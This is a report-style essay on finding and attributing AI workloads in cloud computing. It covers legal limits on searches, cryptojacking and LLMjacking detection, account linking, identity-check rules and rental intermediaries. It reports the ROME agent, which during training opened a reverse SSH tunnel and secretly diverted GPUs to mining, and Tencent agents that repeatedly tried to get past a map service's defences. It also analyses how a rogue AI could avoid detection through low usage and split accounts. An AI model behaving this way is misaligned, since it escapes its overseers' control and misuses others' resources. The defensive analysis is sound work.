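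The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting data does not give it constitutional protection, just as writing in code or a foreign language had never protected a text. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since treated digital data differently, notably in cases about searching phones and tracking their location. No court has settled whether encryption gives data in a cloud constitutional protection. Courts disagree about whether customers give up their privacy when they accept a provider's terms of service.

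Most of what a confidential machine leaves visible has much less legal protection. Courts have long held that people can't expect privacy in routine records they give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. By analogy, Lu expects that governments could require providers to report payment details, internet addresses and the amount of computation a customer used. Requiring providers to judge whether a model might be dangerous would be harder to defend, because they would have to give an opinion and might need access to the customer's data.

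Lu's other objection rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. American courts have treated some computer code as speech, so an order to write a decryption tool could count as compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, and the court never resolved the issue. This seems the weaker of Lu's two objections, because several scholars argue that code that merely performs a function isn't protected speech, and the appeals court that issued the best-known decision treating code as speech later withdrew it.

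Neither objection would necessarily prevent investigators from searching the machine that attacked the bank. The Fourth Amendment allows searches with a valid warrant, and the address lookup might help justify one. Lu also distinguishes an order about one device from a back door that exposes every customer, which a court would be much more likely to reject. But if the studio used a confidential machine, the provider wouldn't have the memory keys, so a warrant served on the provider would produce only encrypted data. The investigators would need the cooperation of the studio or whoever had taken over its account.

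## Stolen cloud accounts: how illicit mining and model use are detected

If a thief has taken over the design studio's account, the studio will probably be glad to let investigators inspect its machines. Providers have plenty of experience with this kind of theft, because criminals can turn computing power into money. In cryptojacking, criminals mine cryptocurrency on machines the victim is paying for, doing calculations that the currency rewards with new coins, which they keep. Google examined a sample of compromised cloud instances in 2021 and found criminals mining on 86 per cent of them, according to ZDNet's *Google Cloud launches agentless cryptojacking malware scanner*.

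LLMjacking is a newer kind of theft with a similar purpose. The security company Sysdig coined the term for using someone else's access to large language models (LLMs) in the cloud, through stolen credentials or a server that its owner left open to the internet. The thief may use the model or sell the access.

These thefts are the closest large-scale precedent for finding a runaway AI system in a cloud, because the provider has to find, among the many workloads its customers started, one that the account holder didn't. Such thefts are common. In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at Pillar Security ran decoy AI servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, Techzine reports. Three linked groups found exposed servers, checked that the access worked and sold it.

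### From login to mining in ten minutes

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. The thieves had valid credentials with almost full control of the victims' accounts, so their logins worked normally. But GuardDuty, AWS's intrusion detection service, flagged their connections as unusual because they came from a network and location the victims didn't use.

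The thieves then asked AWS how many machines each account was allowed to run. They also sent several requests to start machines, using the "dry run" option, which tests whether a login has permission without starting anything. Few businesses do this routinely, so AWS suggests treating it as an early warning.

The thieves had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. They set up 14 groups of machines, some with GPUs and some with ordinary processors. Each group was to start with 20 machines and could grow automatically to 999, for a total of 280 at the start and nearly 14,000 at most, although the accounts' limits would have stopped most of them from starting. The thieves also created dozens of container clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack.

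A request for GPUs looks the same whether the thief wants to mine cryptocurrency or run GLM-5.2. The network traffic was better evidence, because the miners contacted three addresses of a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and shares out the coins. GuardDuty keeps a list of such addresses and raises an alert when a customer's machine contacts one.

AWS's engineers recognised the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts, a comparison no single victim could have made. AWS says it alerted customers quickly, but it doesn't give the time to detection or the victims' losses. On Azure, miners that start within ten minutes could be running before the customer saw any record of the login's activity, because entries in the activity log can take 20 minutes to appear.

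The thieves also prepared for discovery. They turned on a setting that protects machines from accidental deletion, so a victim's automatic clean-up could fail until somebody turned the setting off. They also created a user with permission to send email, apparently for phishing, and that user would have remained if the victim deleted only the miners.

### What the customer has to switch on

Most of these defences work only for customers who have chosen them.

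| Signal | Who looks for it | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Similar attacks on several accounts | AWS's security engineers | Nothing, as far as AWS's account shows |
| Unusual logins and commands, traffic to mining pools | GuardDuty's basic plan | Switch on GuardDuty in every account and region |
| A mining program running inside a machine or container | GuardDuty's Runtime Monitoring | Switch on this extra feature |
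| Mining software in a machine's memory | Google's VM Threat Detection | Subscribe to the premium security service, which starts the scans automatically |
| Unexpected spending or model use | The customer, or limits that the provider enforces | Set the alarms, spending caps and quotas |

The advice to cover every region matters because a thief may start machines in a region where the business has none, and where nobody at the business would normally look. AWS credits the discovery to both GuardDuty and its own automated monitoring, so it is unclear how much its engineers can learn about accounts that don't use GuardDuty.

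### Looking for miners in memory

Scanning a machine's memory can reveal a miner even if it avoids known mining pools. In 2022, Google announced VM Threat Detection, which scans memory from the hypervisor. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* describes it as the first such service from a major cloud provider that didn't need software inside the customer's machine.

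A criminal could defeat the Google Cloud scanner's comparison of memory hashes by altering the mining program. But a second test looks for patterns such as the constants used in proof-of-work, the repeated calculation that many cryptocurrencies require. These patterns are harder to remove, because a miner that does a different calculation earns nothing. According to Google Cloud, the scanner also considers the names of programs and how much processor time each one uses.

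The scans are half an hour apart, so a miner that starts just after one can run for almost 30 minutes before the next. A machine that exists for 20 minutes is scanned only when it is created, probably before anyone has loaded a miner. The memory scanner doesn't support Arm processors and recognises few miners written for Windows.

Adapting this method to AI systems would take more than adding GLM-5.2 to the list. Google Cloud describes scanning the virtual machine's memory and doesn't mention GPU memory, where a model's weights normally are. Serving software such as vLLM does occupy ordinary memory, but scanning for it would flag thousands of legitimate customers.

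### Half a million requests in a working day

A thief who wants to use a language model doesn't have to rent a GPU if the victim's account gives access to hosted models. Early LLMjackers used models that the victim had already activated. CyberInsider reports that by 2024 they were activating models themselves, and that Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to AWS's model service on 11 July that year, or about one a second.

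*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. The paper draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security company, investigated in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and that losses at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. At $100,000 a day, it takes ten days to lose $1 million, so some of these thefts may have gone on for days.

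*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that ran up almost $1 million in charges on a victim's account while offering unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Such resellers bundle many stolen keys behind one gateway, so the requests made with a single key may come from many unrelated people. This makes the requests hard to attribute, even for a company that can read every prompt.

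In several cases the victim had never used a hosted model before, so the first activation was the clearest warning. The Google researchers advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. A company that already uses the same model every day won't get this warning, and has to look for a change in the number of requests, the time of day they are made or the login used.

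Sugue describes a "burn and rotate" method, in which a thief kept creating and deleting service accounts (logins meant for programs) and watched the provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed. This made the login useless as a clue. A limit on the whole customer account should still work against this method, though a limit on each login would do little because every new login starts from zero.

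Cost alarms are the last line of defence, and a slow one. If an alarm goes off when spending passes a threshold, then

loss = threshold + cost per hour × (billing delay + response time)

A theft of $100,000 a day costs about $4,170 an hour. If the victim sets the alarm at $1,000, the billing figures arrive eight hours late and staff take two hours to respond, the loss is about $42,700. Setting the alarm at zero would save only $1,000, because nearly all the loss comes from the delays. A spending cap that automatically cuts off service removes the two-hour response delay. A quota on requests per minute works even sooner, because the provider can count requests as they arrive. But either limit can also shut down the victim's own service on a busy day, which is presumably why many customers set high limits or none at all.

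### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Cancelling a stolen key is much easier than finding out who used it. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes the company's action against a group it calls Storm-2139. Members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered the services to get around safeguards and resold access to people who made, among other things, sexual images of celebrities.

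Microsoft could tell whose credentials the group had stolen, but that identified only the victims. In December 2024, it sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on, and the case helped the company gather more information. After the court papers became public in January, group members began to blame one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender of one email claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users.

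By February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but didn't name them because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft took about two months after filing the lawsuit to name anyone, even with a court's help and informants inside the group. An AI system that controlled a workload alone would have no associates to inform on it. Microsoft doesn't explain how it first noticed the thefts or how long they had gone on.

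### The agent that mined during its own training

In one case, staff looking for an intruder found that it was the AI system they were training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a research team linked to Alibaba, describes the system, an agent called ROME that writes and runs code. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in environments meant to be closed off.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team had seen no sign of a problem in its training metrics.

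Staff first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder, which was a reasonable guess given how common cryptojacking is. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent issuing the commands.

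The agent once opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a connection starts inside a network and lets an outside computer send commands back in, so it can get past a firewall that blocks incoming traffic. The agent also diverted GPUs from its own training to mining. Its tasks neither included nor required any of this.

The logs make it unlikely that an outside intruder was responsible. It is much less clear why training led to mining. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour a side effect of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning, but this describes the circumstances more than the cause. Its account of the incident does not give the number of GPUs, the duration or the cost.

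Few people outside the field seem to have noticed until Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported the story in March 2026. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who campaigns against building superintelligent AI, objected in *Rogue AI is already here* that nobody had explained the behaviour and that AI developers have no duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate. Krueger has a point about the lack of any duty. The public knows about ROME because the team chose to write about it.

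The firewall detected the agent's traffic because it resembled ordinary criminal activity. The firewall could identify the servers involved, but the team needed its own training records to trace the traffic to the agent. A less curious customer who received the same alerts might have assumed a thief was responsible, changed its passwords and continued training.

### An AI system on a paid account

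Now suppose the operator who attacked the bank opened their own account instead of using the studio's stolen one, pays for eight GPUs every month and runs GLM-5.2 on them. Most of the signals that expose a miner disappear.

Activity counts as unusual only if it differs from what the account normally does. A business that has never rented a GPU stands out when it suddenly asks for 280 machines, but an operator who has run a language model since opening the account does not, because that is the account's normal use. The operator also decides which optional security services to switch on, and has no reason to buy a scanner that might expose the workload.

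A miner is also unwelcome almost anywhere on a business's servers, so recognising the kind of program is enough to raise suspicion. GPU telemetry can also identify miners, since the classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* could tell mining from AI work. GLM-5.2 has a fixed signature too, but language models are a large part of what cloud customers pay for, so finding it on a machine is no reason to suspect the customer.

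AI agents are also harder than miners to detect by known destinations. A miner has to send its results somewhere to get paid, and most use a pool whose address defenders can list. An AI agent might contact the bank, a public code library or a relay that investigators have never seen.

Miners also have reason to use a stolen account heavily, which makes them conspicuous. They earn more the more computation they run, and the account may not last long. A 2019 study of mining detection predicted that a miner could hide by slowing down, but would earn less. An AI agent may need very little computation. *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (Amir, 2026) reports that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, admitted that agents it was testing had made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to find out which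 gate people use at a zoo. They made about 240 attempts a day, far too few to set off a cost alarm.

The Tencent agents also had no victim who would notice a surprising bill. The owner of a stolen account eventually sees the charges and complains, even if the other defences work badly. The bill for a paid account goes to the operator, or to a company that expects to pay for its own AI tests. When criminals open new accounts in bulk with stolen cards, the cardholder may complain, but there is no established customer to do so. If nobody disputes the bill, any complaint has to come from whoever the system attacks.

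The precedent is much better for an AI system that steals its computing power. It would have to log in from somewhere, find out what the account allows and start machines or activate models, and each step can trigger the same alerts as a human thief would. How visible it is after that depends on how much the victim normally spends. If an eight-GPU machine costs $40 an hour, it adds $960 a day to the bill. That would double the design studio's GPU costs, but add less than 1 per cent to those of an AI company that already spends $100,000 a day on GPUs.

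## Linking many accounts to one operator

An operator who pays for their own machines can attract even less attention by spreading the work over several accounts. Someone who rents eight machines with eight GPUs each is a noticeable customer, but eight accounts with one machine each look like eight small businesses. If the provider closes only the account used to attack the bank, the other seven keep running. To stop the whole system, the provider has to find out which accounts the same operator controls.

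### Common control and similarity

Several accounts are under common control when one person, organisation or AI agent decides what all of them do. Accounts can behave alike without being under common control. For example, two strangers who follow vLLM's instructions for GLM-5.2 will rent the same type of machine, use the same container image and submit nearly the same command. One operator might also run the model in one account and a relay in another, and those accounts would look nothing alike.

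Common ownership is different from common control. A thief who takes over ten businesses' accounts controls all ten, though their ownership records have nothing in common. Conversely, two departments of one company have the same owner, but their staff may know nothing about each other's machines.

### Which signals are strongest

The best evidence that one operator controls several accounts is a feature that unrelated customers rarely share by chance. This table lists the main signals, roughly from strongest to weakest.

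| Signal | Why it suggests common control | How unrelated accounts come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| The same login key on machines in several accounts | Whoever holds the key can enter all of them | A contractor looks after several customers, or someone left a key in a public machine image |
| A private machine image | One party probably built it | Several customers bought it from the same software company |
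| An identity document | One person opened the accounts | Criminals sold copies of a stolen passport |
| A payment card or bank account | One party pays for everything | An agency pays for its clients, or several thieves use the same stolen card |
| A recovery email address or phone number | Whoever controls it can reset every password | An IT contractor set up the accounts, or the number is a rented one |
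| A device, recognised by a cookie or its browser settings | One person logs in to all of them | Colleagues share a computer, or own identical ones |
| Traffic between the accounts' machines | The machines work together | One customer buys a service from the other |
| Synchronised timing | One program starts and stops the machines | Many people schedule jobs on the hour |
| A shared internet address | The logins come from one place | Hundreds of people use the same proxy or gateway |

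A provider that has already investigated some operators can estimate the strength of each signal as a ratio:

strength = chance of a match under one operator ÷ chance of a match between strangers

Suppose two accounts under one operator start their machines in the same minute 90 per cent of the time, and two unrelated accounts do so 5 per cent of the time. The strength of this evidence is the ratio of the two rates, which is 18. If two accounts under one operator share a payment card 30 per cent of the time, and two unrelated accounts do so once in a million pairs, the strength is 300,000. A shared card is therefore much stronger evidence, even though most pairs of accounts under one operator don't share one.

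If the two signals were independent, their strengths would multiply to 5.4 million. But signals often have a common cause. People in one office share an internet address, working hours and perhaps a company card, so counting these as three separate coincidences would exaggerate the evidence.

Accounts that share no signals may still belong to the same operator. A careful operator can easily change internet addresses and start machines at random times. Keeping payment methods and identity documents separate takes more effort, and the operator has to do it every time. One lapse, such as using an old login key on a new machine, can link two otherwise unconnected accounts.

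### How one false link merges strangers

Even a very accurate test makes many mistakes when a provider compares every account with every other. The number of pairs among *n* accounts is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a test wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it produces about 500,000 false links. Suppose 1,000 operators each hold 20 of these accounts, which gives 190,000 true pairs. Even if the test found all of them, only about 28 per cent of its links would be correct.

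The provider then has to group linked accounts into clusters, treating each cluster as one operator. The simplest method follows every chain of links. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a recovery address with C, all three go into one cluster even though A and C share nothing. This helps the provider find operators who don't use the same detail on all their accounts, but one mistaken link can merge the accounts of unrelated operators.

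Suppose an IT contractor set up accounts for 60 small businesses and gave its own email address as the recovery contact for each. A criminal steals one client's card and uses it to open 30 accounts. The card links that client to the criminal's accounts, and the email address links the client to the other 59 businesses. The provider now has a cluster of 90 accounts, and closing them all would cut off 60 innocent businesses.

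With enough false links, the clusters no longer show which accounts share an operator. The 500,000 false links in the earlier example give each account one on average. In a random network, that is the threshold at which small groups begin to join into one enormous group. If the error rate doubled to two in a million and the false links were random, about 80 per cent of all accounts would end up in a single cluster.

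False links tend to come from attributes that unrelated customers share, such as an IP address. If 400 customers connect through the same gateway, they produce 79,800 pairs with a matching address. The provider could ignore any address used by more than, say, 50 accounts, but it would then also ignore an address from which one operator runs hundreds of accounts.

A safer rule is to require two independent signals for each link and to have someone check any link that is the only one connecting two groups of accounts. In the contractor's case, a reviewer would see that only the card connects the 60 businesses to the 30 new accounts, and could ask the cardholder about it. This stricter rule will miss some operators who have separated their accounts well.

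Investigators get far fewer false links when they start with one known account. At the same error rate, comparing the bank attacker's account with the other 999,999 should produce about one false link. Repeating the search from each linked account adds about one more, so investigators should check each link before following it further.

### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes account linking on a large scale. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The companies allegedly wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell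 it.

The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for any one customer. According to Anthropic, the accounts stood out when it compared them:

- DeepSeek's accounts, which produced over 150,000 exchanges, had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.
- Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for over 3.4 million exchanges. They were of several types, which made it harder to see that they belonged together. Information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
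- Anthropic linked over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax through information attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and found that the timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans.

Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, received supporting evidence from other companies. But its strongest advantage was being able to read the prompts. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for expert data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data, even though any one of those requests looks harmless.

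A company that rents out raw machines can't see the prompts. It can still compare payments, addresses and timing across accounts, and it has additional evidence in login keys, machine images and traffic between accounts. But if eight accounts each run GLM-5.2 on rented GPUs, the provider can't tell that they are all working through the same list of banks.

One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the alleged distillation with other customers' requests. Although one business controlled all the accounts, many unrelated people may have written the prompts. It would be reasonable to close all the accounts because they were fraudulent, but not to treat every user as part of a distillation campaign.

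Anthropic doesn't say how long any of the campaigns ran before it detected them. It detected MiniMax's while the campaign was still active and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By then, the accounts may already have supplied millions of answers. Banning accounts individually had limited effect because the networks replaced each one.

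Anthropic says it has high confidence in its conclusions, but it published neither the underlying records nor an error rate, and the accused companies are its competitors. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This makes Anthropic's accusation more plausible, at least for DeepSeek, but it doesn't help outsiders judge how many of the 24,000 accounts Anthropic attributed correctly.

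### Know-your-customer checks

Providers could link accounts more easily if they collected better information when customers open them. Banks already do this through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that sell large amounts of computing power to run similar checks.

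Under the proposal, a company would give proof of incorporation, its registered address, and the names of its directors and beneficial owners. US financial rules define a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing power was for, and watch for use that didn't fit the answer. It would also have to report high-risk customers to the government and detect a single customer posing as several.

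Egan and Heim suggest in a footnote that checking that a customer is a legitimate legal entity could stop a rogue AI system from acquiring machines to copy itself. But their scheme would apply only above roughly the amount of computation used to train the largest models of 2023, such as GPT-4. That much computation cost an estimated $50 million. At $40 an hour, an eight-GPU machine costs about $350,000 a year, so an AI system could run on one for decades without reaching the threshold.

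In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule that would require US infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or hold accounts (Department of Commerce, 2024). This would apply even to a customer who rented a single machine and wasn't training a large model. Providers would need a written identification programme, according to the National Law Review. They would also have to report foreign customers' training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider couldn't avoid this duty by deliberately ignoring training that was probably happening.

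That rule still appears to be only a proposal in late 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as neither enacted nor final. The rule was based on two executive orders, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the one on AI training.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the US government apply export controls to the remote use of American technology, including chips, if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The bill would not itself impose identity checks, but if officials used the new power, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026,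 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it as awaiting action in a Senate committee, and there is no sign that it has become law since.

A narrower rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), already took effect on 19 November under existing export-control law. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting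 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule applies above a threshold of 12 million in total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule also covers data centres outside the United States. A US provider that rents eight GPUs to a domestic customer still seems to have no general duty to verify the customer's identity.

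### How much identity checks would help

Identity checks would tie each account to a person or company that investigators could question and a court could name in an order. If three accounts belonged to three companies with the same beneficial owner, the provider could still link them after changes of address, device and payment card.

Identity checks would be most effective against operators who need many accounts. Suppose a false identity that passes the check costs $50. An operator with 20,000 accounts would then spend $1 million, and more whenever the provider banned some of them. The bank's attacker, who needs only eight accounts, would spend $400.

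An operator can also pass the checks without revealing who they are. Shell companies can hide their true owners, as Tan notes, and a stolen passport identifies its rightful holder, not the person using it. If the attacker takes over the design studio's existing account, the provider will have accurate documents for the wrong person. An AI agent could do the same with any verified account whose credentials it obtained. Repeated checks might catch some of these changes of control, but in November 2026 US officials proposed making permanent an exemption that lets banks skip new ownership checks when an existing company customer opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026).

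Checks in banking are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022. They expected their scheme to cost much less because it would affect a handful of customers at large providers. The 2024 proposal would apply much more widely. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group that responded to it, are small or medium-sized businesses (i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024)). For a small host that sells servers at $10 a month, even a few dollars per check could consume much of a new customer's first payment.

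The checks would also create large collections of passports and home addresses. Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* advised companies to consider whether they could store such data securely. If they couldn't, a data breach would harm honest customers and give criminals more identities for opening accounts. Some people, such as journalists publishing material that a government wants to suppress, also have good reasons to rent a server without giving their names.

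Tan suggests strict checks for customers connected to companies already under US restrictions, and for anyone who rents more than a certain amount of computing power. This would spare most small customers the cost and loss of privacy, but it would also give operators a reason to split their work among accounts that each stay below the limit. Bank customers split transactions in the same way when banks had to report those above $10,000, and US law now makes this a crime. A provider with a threshold therefore still has to link accounts from payments, keys and timing, because the customers it most wants to identify may never rent enough through one account to trigger the checks.

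## Resellers, marketplaces and decentralized networks between provider and user

Even an accurate identity check establishes only who opened an account, and the account holder may rent computing to others. In July, viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), a market directory, listed 588 companies offering GPU computing. Network evidence had confirmed that 157 of them operate their own GPU computing. The others aren't necessarily resellers, but customers and machine owners may have trouble identifying each other.

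Suppose the bank's attacker rents eight GPUs for GLM-5.2 through an intermediary, without confidential computing. The table shows who would probably hold the information and controls that investigators need.

| Rental chain | Holds the user's identity | Can read the machine | Can cut power or network | Receives the complaint first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud that leases GPUs from a smaller one | The large cloud | Depends on who manages the host software, and on its design | The smaller cloud for power, either for the network | The large cloud, if it supplies the internet address |
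| Reseller that pools its users in one account | The reseller, if it asked | The reseller, if it manages the machines | The provider for a whole machine, the reseller for one user | The provider, which contacts the reseller |
| Marketplace for privately owned machines | The marketplace and its payment processor | The machine's owner | The owner, while the marketplace can stop the job | The owner's internet provider or data centre |
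| Blockchain-based network | The payment company, or nobody | The machine's owner | The owner | The owner's internet provider or data centre |

### Capacity leased from another cloud

When a large cloud runs short of GPUs, it can lease some from a smaller company, as Microsoft has done with CoreWeave. The attacker opens an account with the large cloud, whose control plane places the instance in the smaller company's building. The smaller company may know only that the large cloud rents the whole hall. It can cut the power to a rack, but it needs the large cloud to identify which rack is running the attacker's instance. The contracts are rarely public, so the first row of the table is an informed guess.

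A broker can also keep customers and providers anonymous to each other before they sign anything. NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* describes a service that matches customers with clouds that have GPUs available. The service hides both parties' identities during selection and negotiation so that customers choose on technical grounds. NVIDIA has a record of both sides because everyone must register with a business email address, but a supplier can't investigate a customer until it learns the customer's name.

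Chinese companies have used foreign data centres to reach chips that US export rules restrict. Tan describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, remotely used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

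These rentals were legal at the time, and Tan stresses that they were not secret. The data centres presumably knew their customers. But anyone tracking the chips by owner or location would have found only an Indonesian or Japanese business, not the Chinese company using them. Both deals appear well above the threshold in the US licensing rule of November 2026, which requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

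### One account for many users

A reseller buys computing power from a provider and sells it to its own customers. Under its *Reseller Agreement*, the GPU company GMI Cloud can cancel an order that fails its credit and compliance checks, but the credit line it checks is the reseller's. In its October acceptable use policy, Google Cloud (2025) required resellers not to let their users break its rules. This clause gives Google grounds to act against the reseller but doesn't give it the user's name.

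Suppose a reseller has 300 customers in one account. When the bank complains, the provider traces the address to the reseller. If each customer has a separate instance, the provider can disconnect the right one without learning whose it is. But the reseller may have put 30 customers' containers on one large machine, as a company that resells short-lived sandboxes might. The provider must then disconnect all 30 or wait for the reseller to find the right container.

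A provider's own logs may not identify a reseller's individual customers. Runpod's *Keeping Data Secure* describes audit logs that record who did what to which resource, but warns that people who share a login can't be told apart in the log. A reseller that runs everything through one login can make hundreds of people indistinguishable in the same way. Some resellers do this deliberately, and in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described, they mixed the accused companies' requests with those of other customers.

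The internet address may belong to yet another company. Advin Servers, a hosting company, borrows addresses and has agreed with the lenders to act on abuse within a set time. It gives its customers 24 hours to answer a complaint before it suspends the server. A reseller would have to get its customer's answer within those 24 hours. At a less strict host, the delays could add up. If an address lender, a host and a reseller each took 48 hours, which was Worldstream's median, a complaint would take six days to get through all three.

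Akamai sometimes forwards a complaint to the customer. Doing so is also riskier when the customer is a reseller, because the reseller may pass the details on to the attacker.

### Machines from private owners

Vast.ai runs a marketplace where owners of GPUs, from individuals to data centres, rent them to strangers. To rent one, a customer creates a username and password and adds credit by card or cryptocurrency, according to the company's *QuickStart* guide. The company looks more closely at some of its suppliers, and says in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that it documents the identity, ownership and source of funds of the data centres in its "secure cloud". Ordinary verified hosts get a manual reliability test.

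Vast.ai puts each customer's job in a container, which separates customers from one another but doesn't protect them from the machine's owner. The owner normally controls the operating system and can read the container's files. Vast.ai says that hosts have "limited incentive" to look, because they would risk a reputation that takes time to build, but this doesn't make looking any harder. TensorDock, another marketplace, forbids anyone to intercept or monitor a system's data without permission.

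The owner of an eight-GPU server on Vast.ai could therefore probably find the GLM-5.2 files within minutes, while AWS has designed its servers so that its engineers can't. But the owner doesn't know the renter's name, and Vast.ai has no established way for owners to message renters. The renter knows little about the owner either. In their review *Vast.ai*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel object that the service generally describes the company behind a machine only by location.

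If the machine is in someone's home, the bank's IP address lookup leads to a home internet provider. That provider can identify the householder, who at first looks like the attacker. The householder can explain that the machine was rented out through Vast.ai, which has the renter's account. If the renter paid by card, the payment processor, Stripe, has the card number. An investigator who stops after identifying the householder could seize an innocent person's computer.

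Stopping the job is easier, because the owner can unplug the machine and Vast.ai already stops instances when a customer's credit runs out. But Vast.ai also destroys the data as soon as a customer deletes an instance, so an attacker who suspects an investigation can remove the evidence before investigators can collect it.

Runpod combines features of a cloud and a marketplace. It manages customers' accounts, while partner companies run the data centres. On its Secure Cloud service, Runpod doesn't actively monitor workloads, and how long it keeps audit logs depends on the customer's plan. A server with four to eight GPUs can hold several customers' containers, so cutting its power could stop unrelated jobs. Runpod's Community Cloud uses machines from independent hosts. In its May 2026 terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Runpod disclaims responsibility for those hosts' actions.

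### Token-based networks

Akash replaces much of the marketplace company with a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes a rental roughly as follows:

1. The renter publishes the hardware they need on the ledger.
2. Hosts' software submits bids automatically, usually within 30 to 120 seconds.
3. The renter chooses a bid, and the ledger records a lease.
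4. The renter sends the host a manifest, which specifies the containers to run, their settings and any passwords for downloading private images. It goes directly to the host and never appears on the ledger.
5. The host runs the containers and collects payment from money the renter has set aside.

Anyone can see on the ledger which wallet, the renter's payment address, has a lease with which host, but only the renter and the host can see the manifest. Akash Network's *Lease Management* explains how a host can list its leases, match each to a renter's wallet address and read the manifest. If the bank traces the attack to an Akash host, the host may be able to identify the wallet and the container image in a few minutes.

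Identifying the wallet's owner is harder. Akash Network's *Billing & Credits* says that renters can pay from their own wallets without intermediaries, in which case perhaps nobody knows who they are. They can also pay by card or bank transfer, which leaves a payment company with a record.

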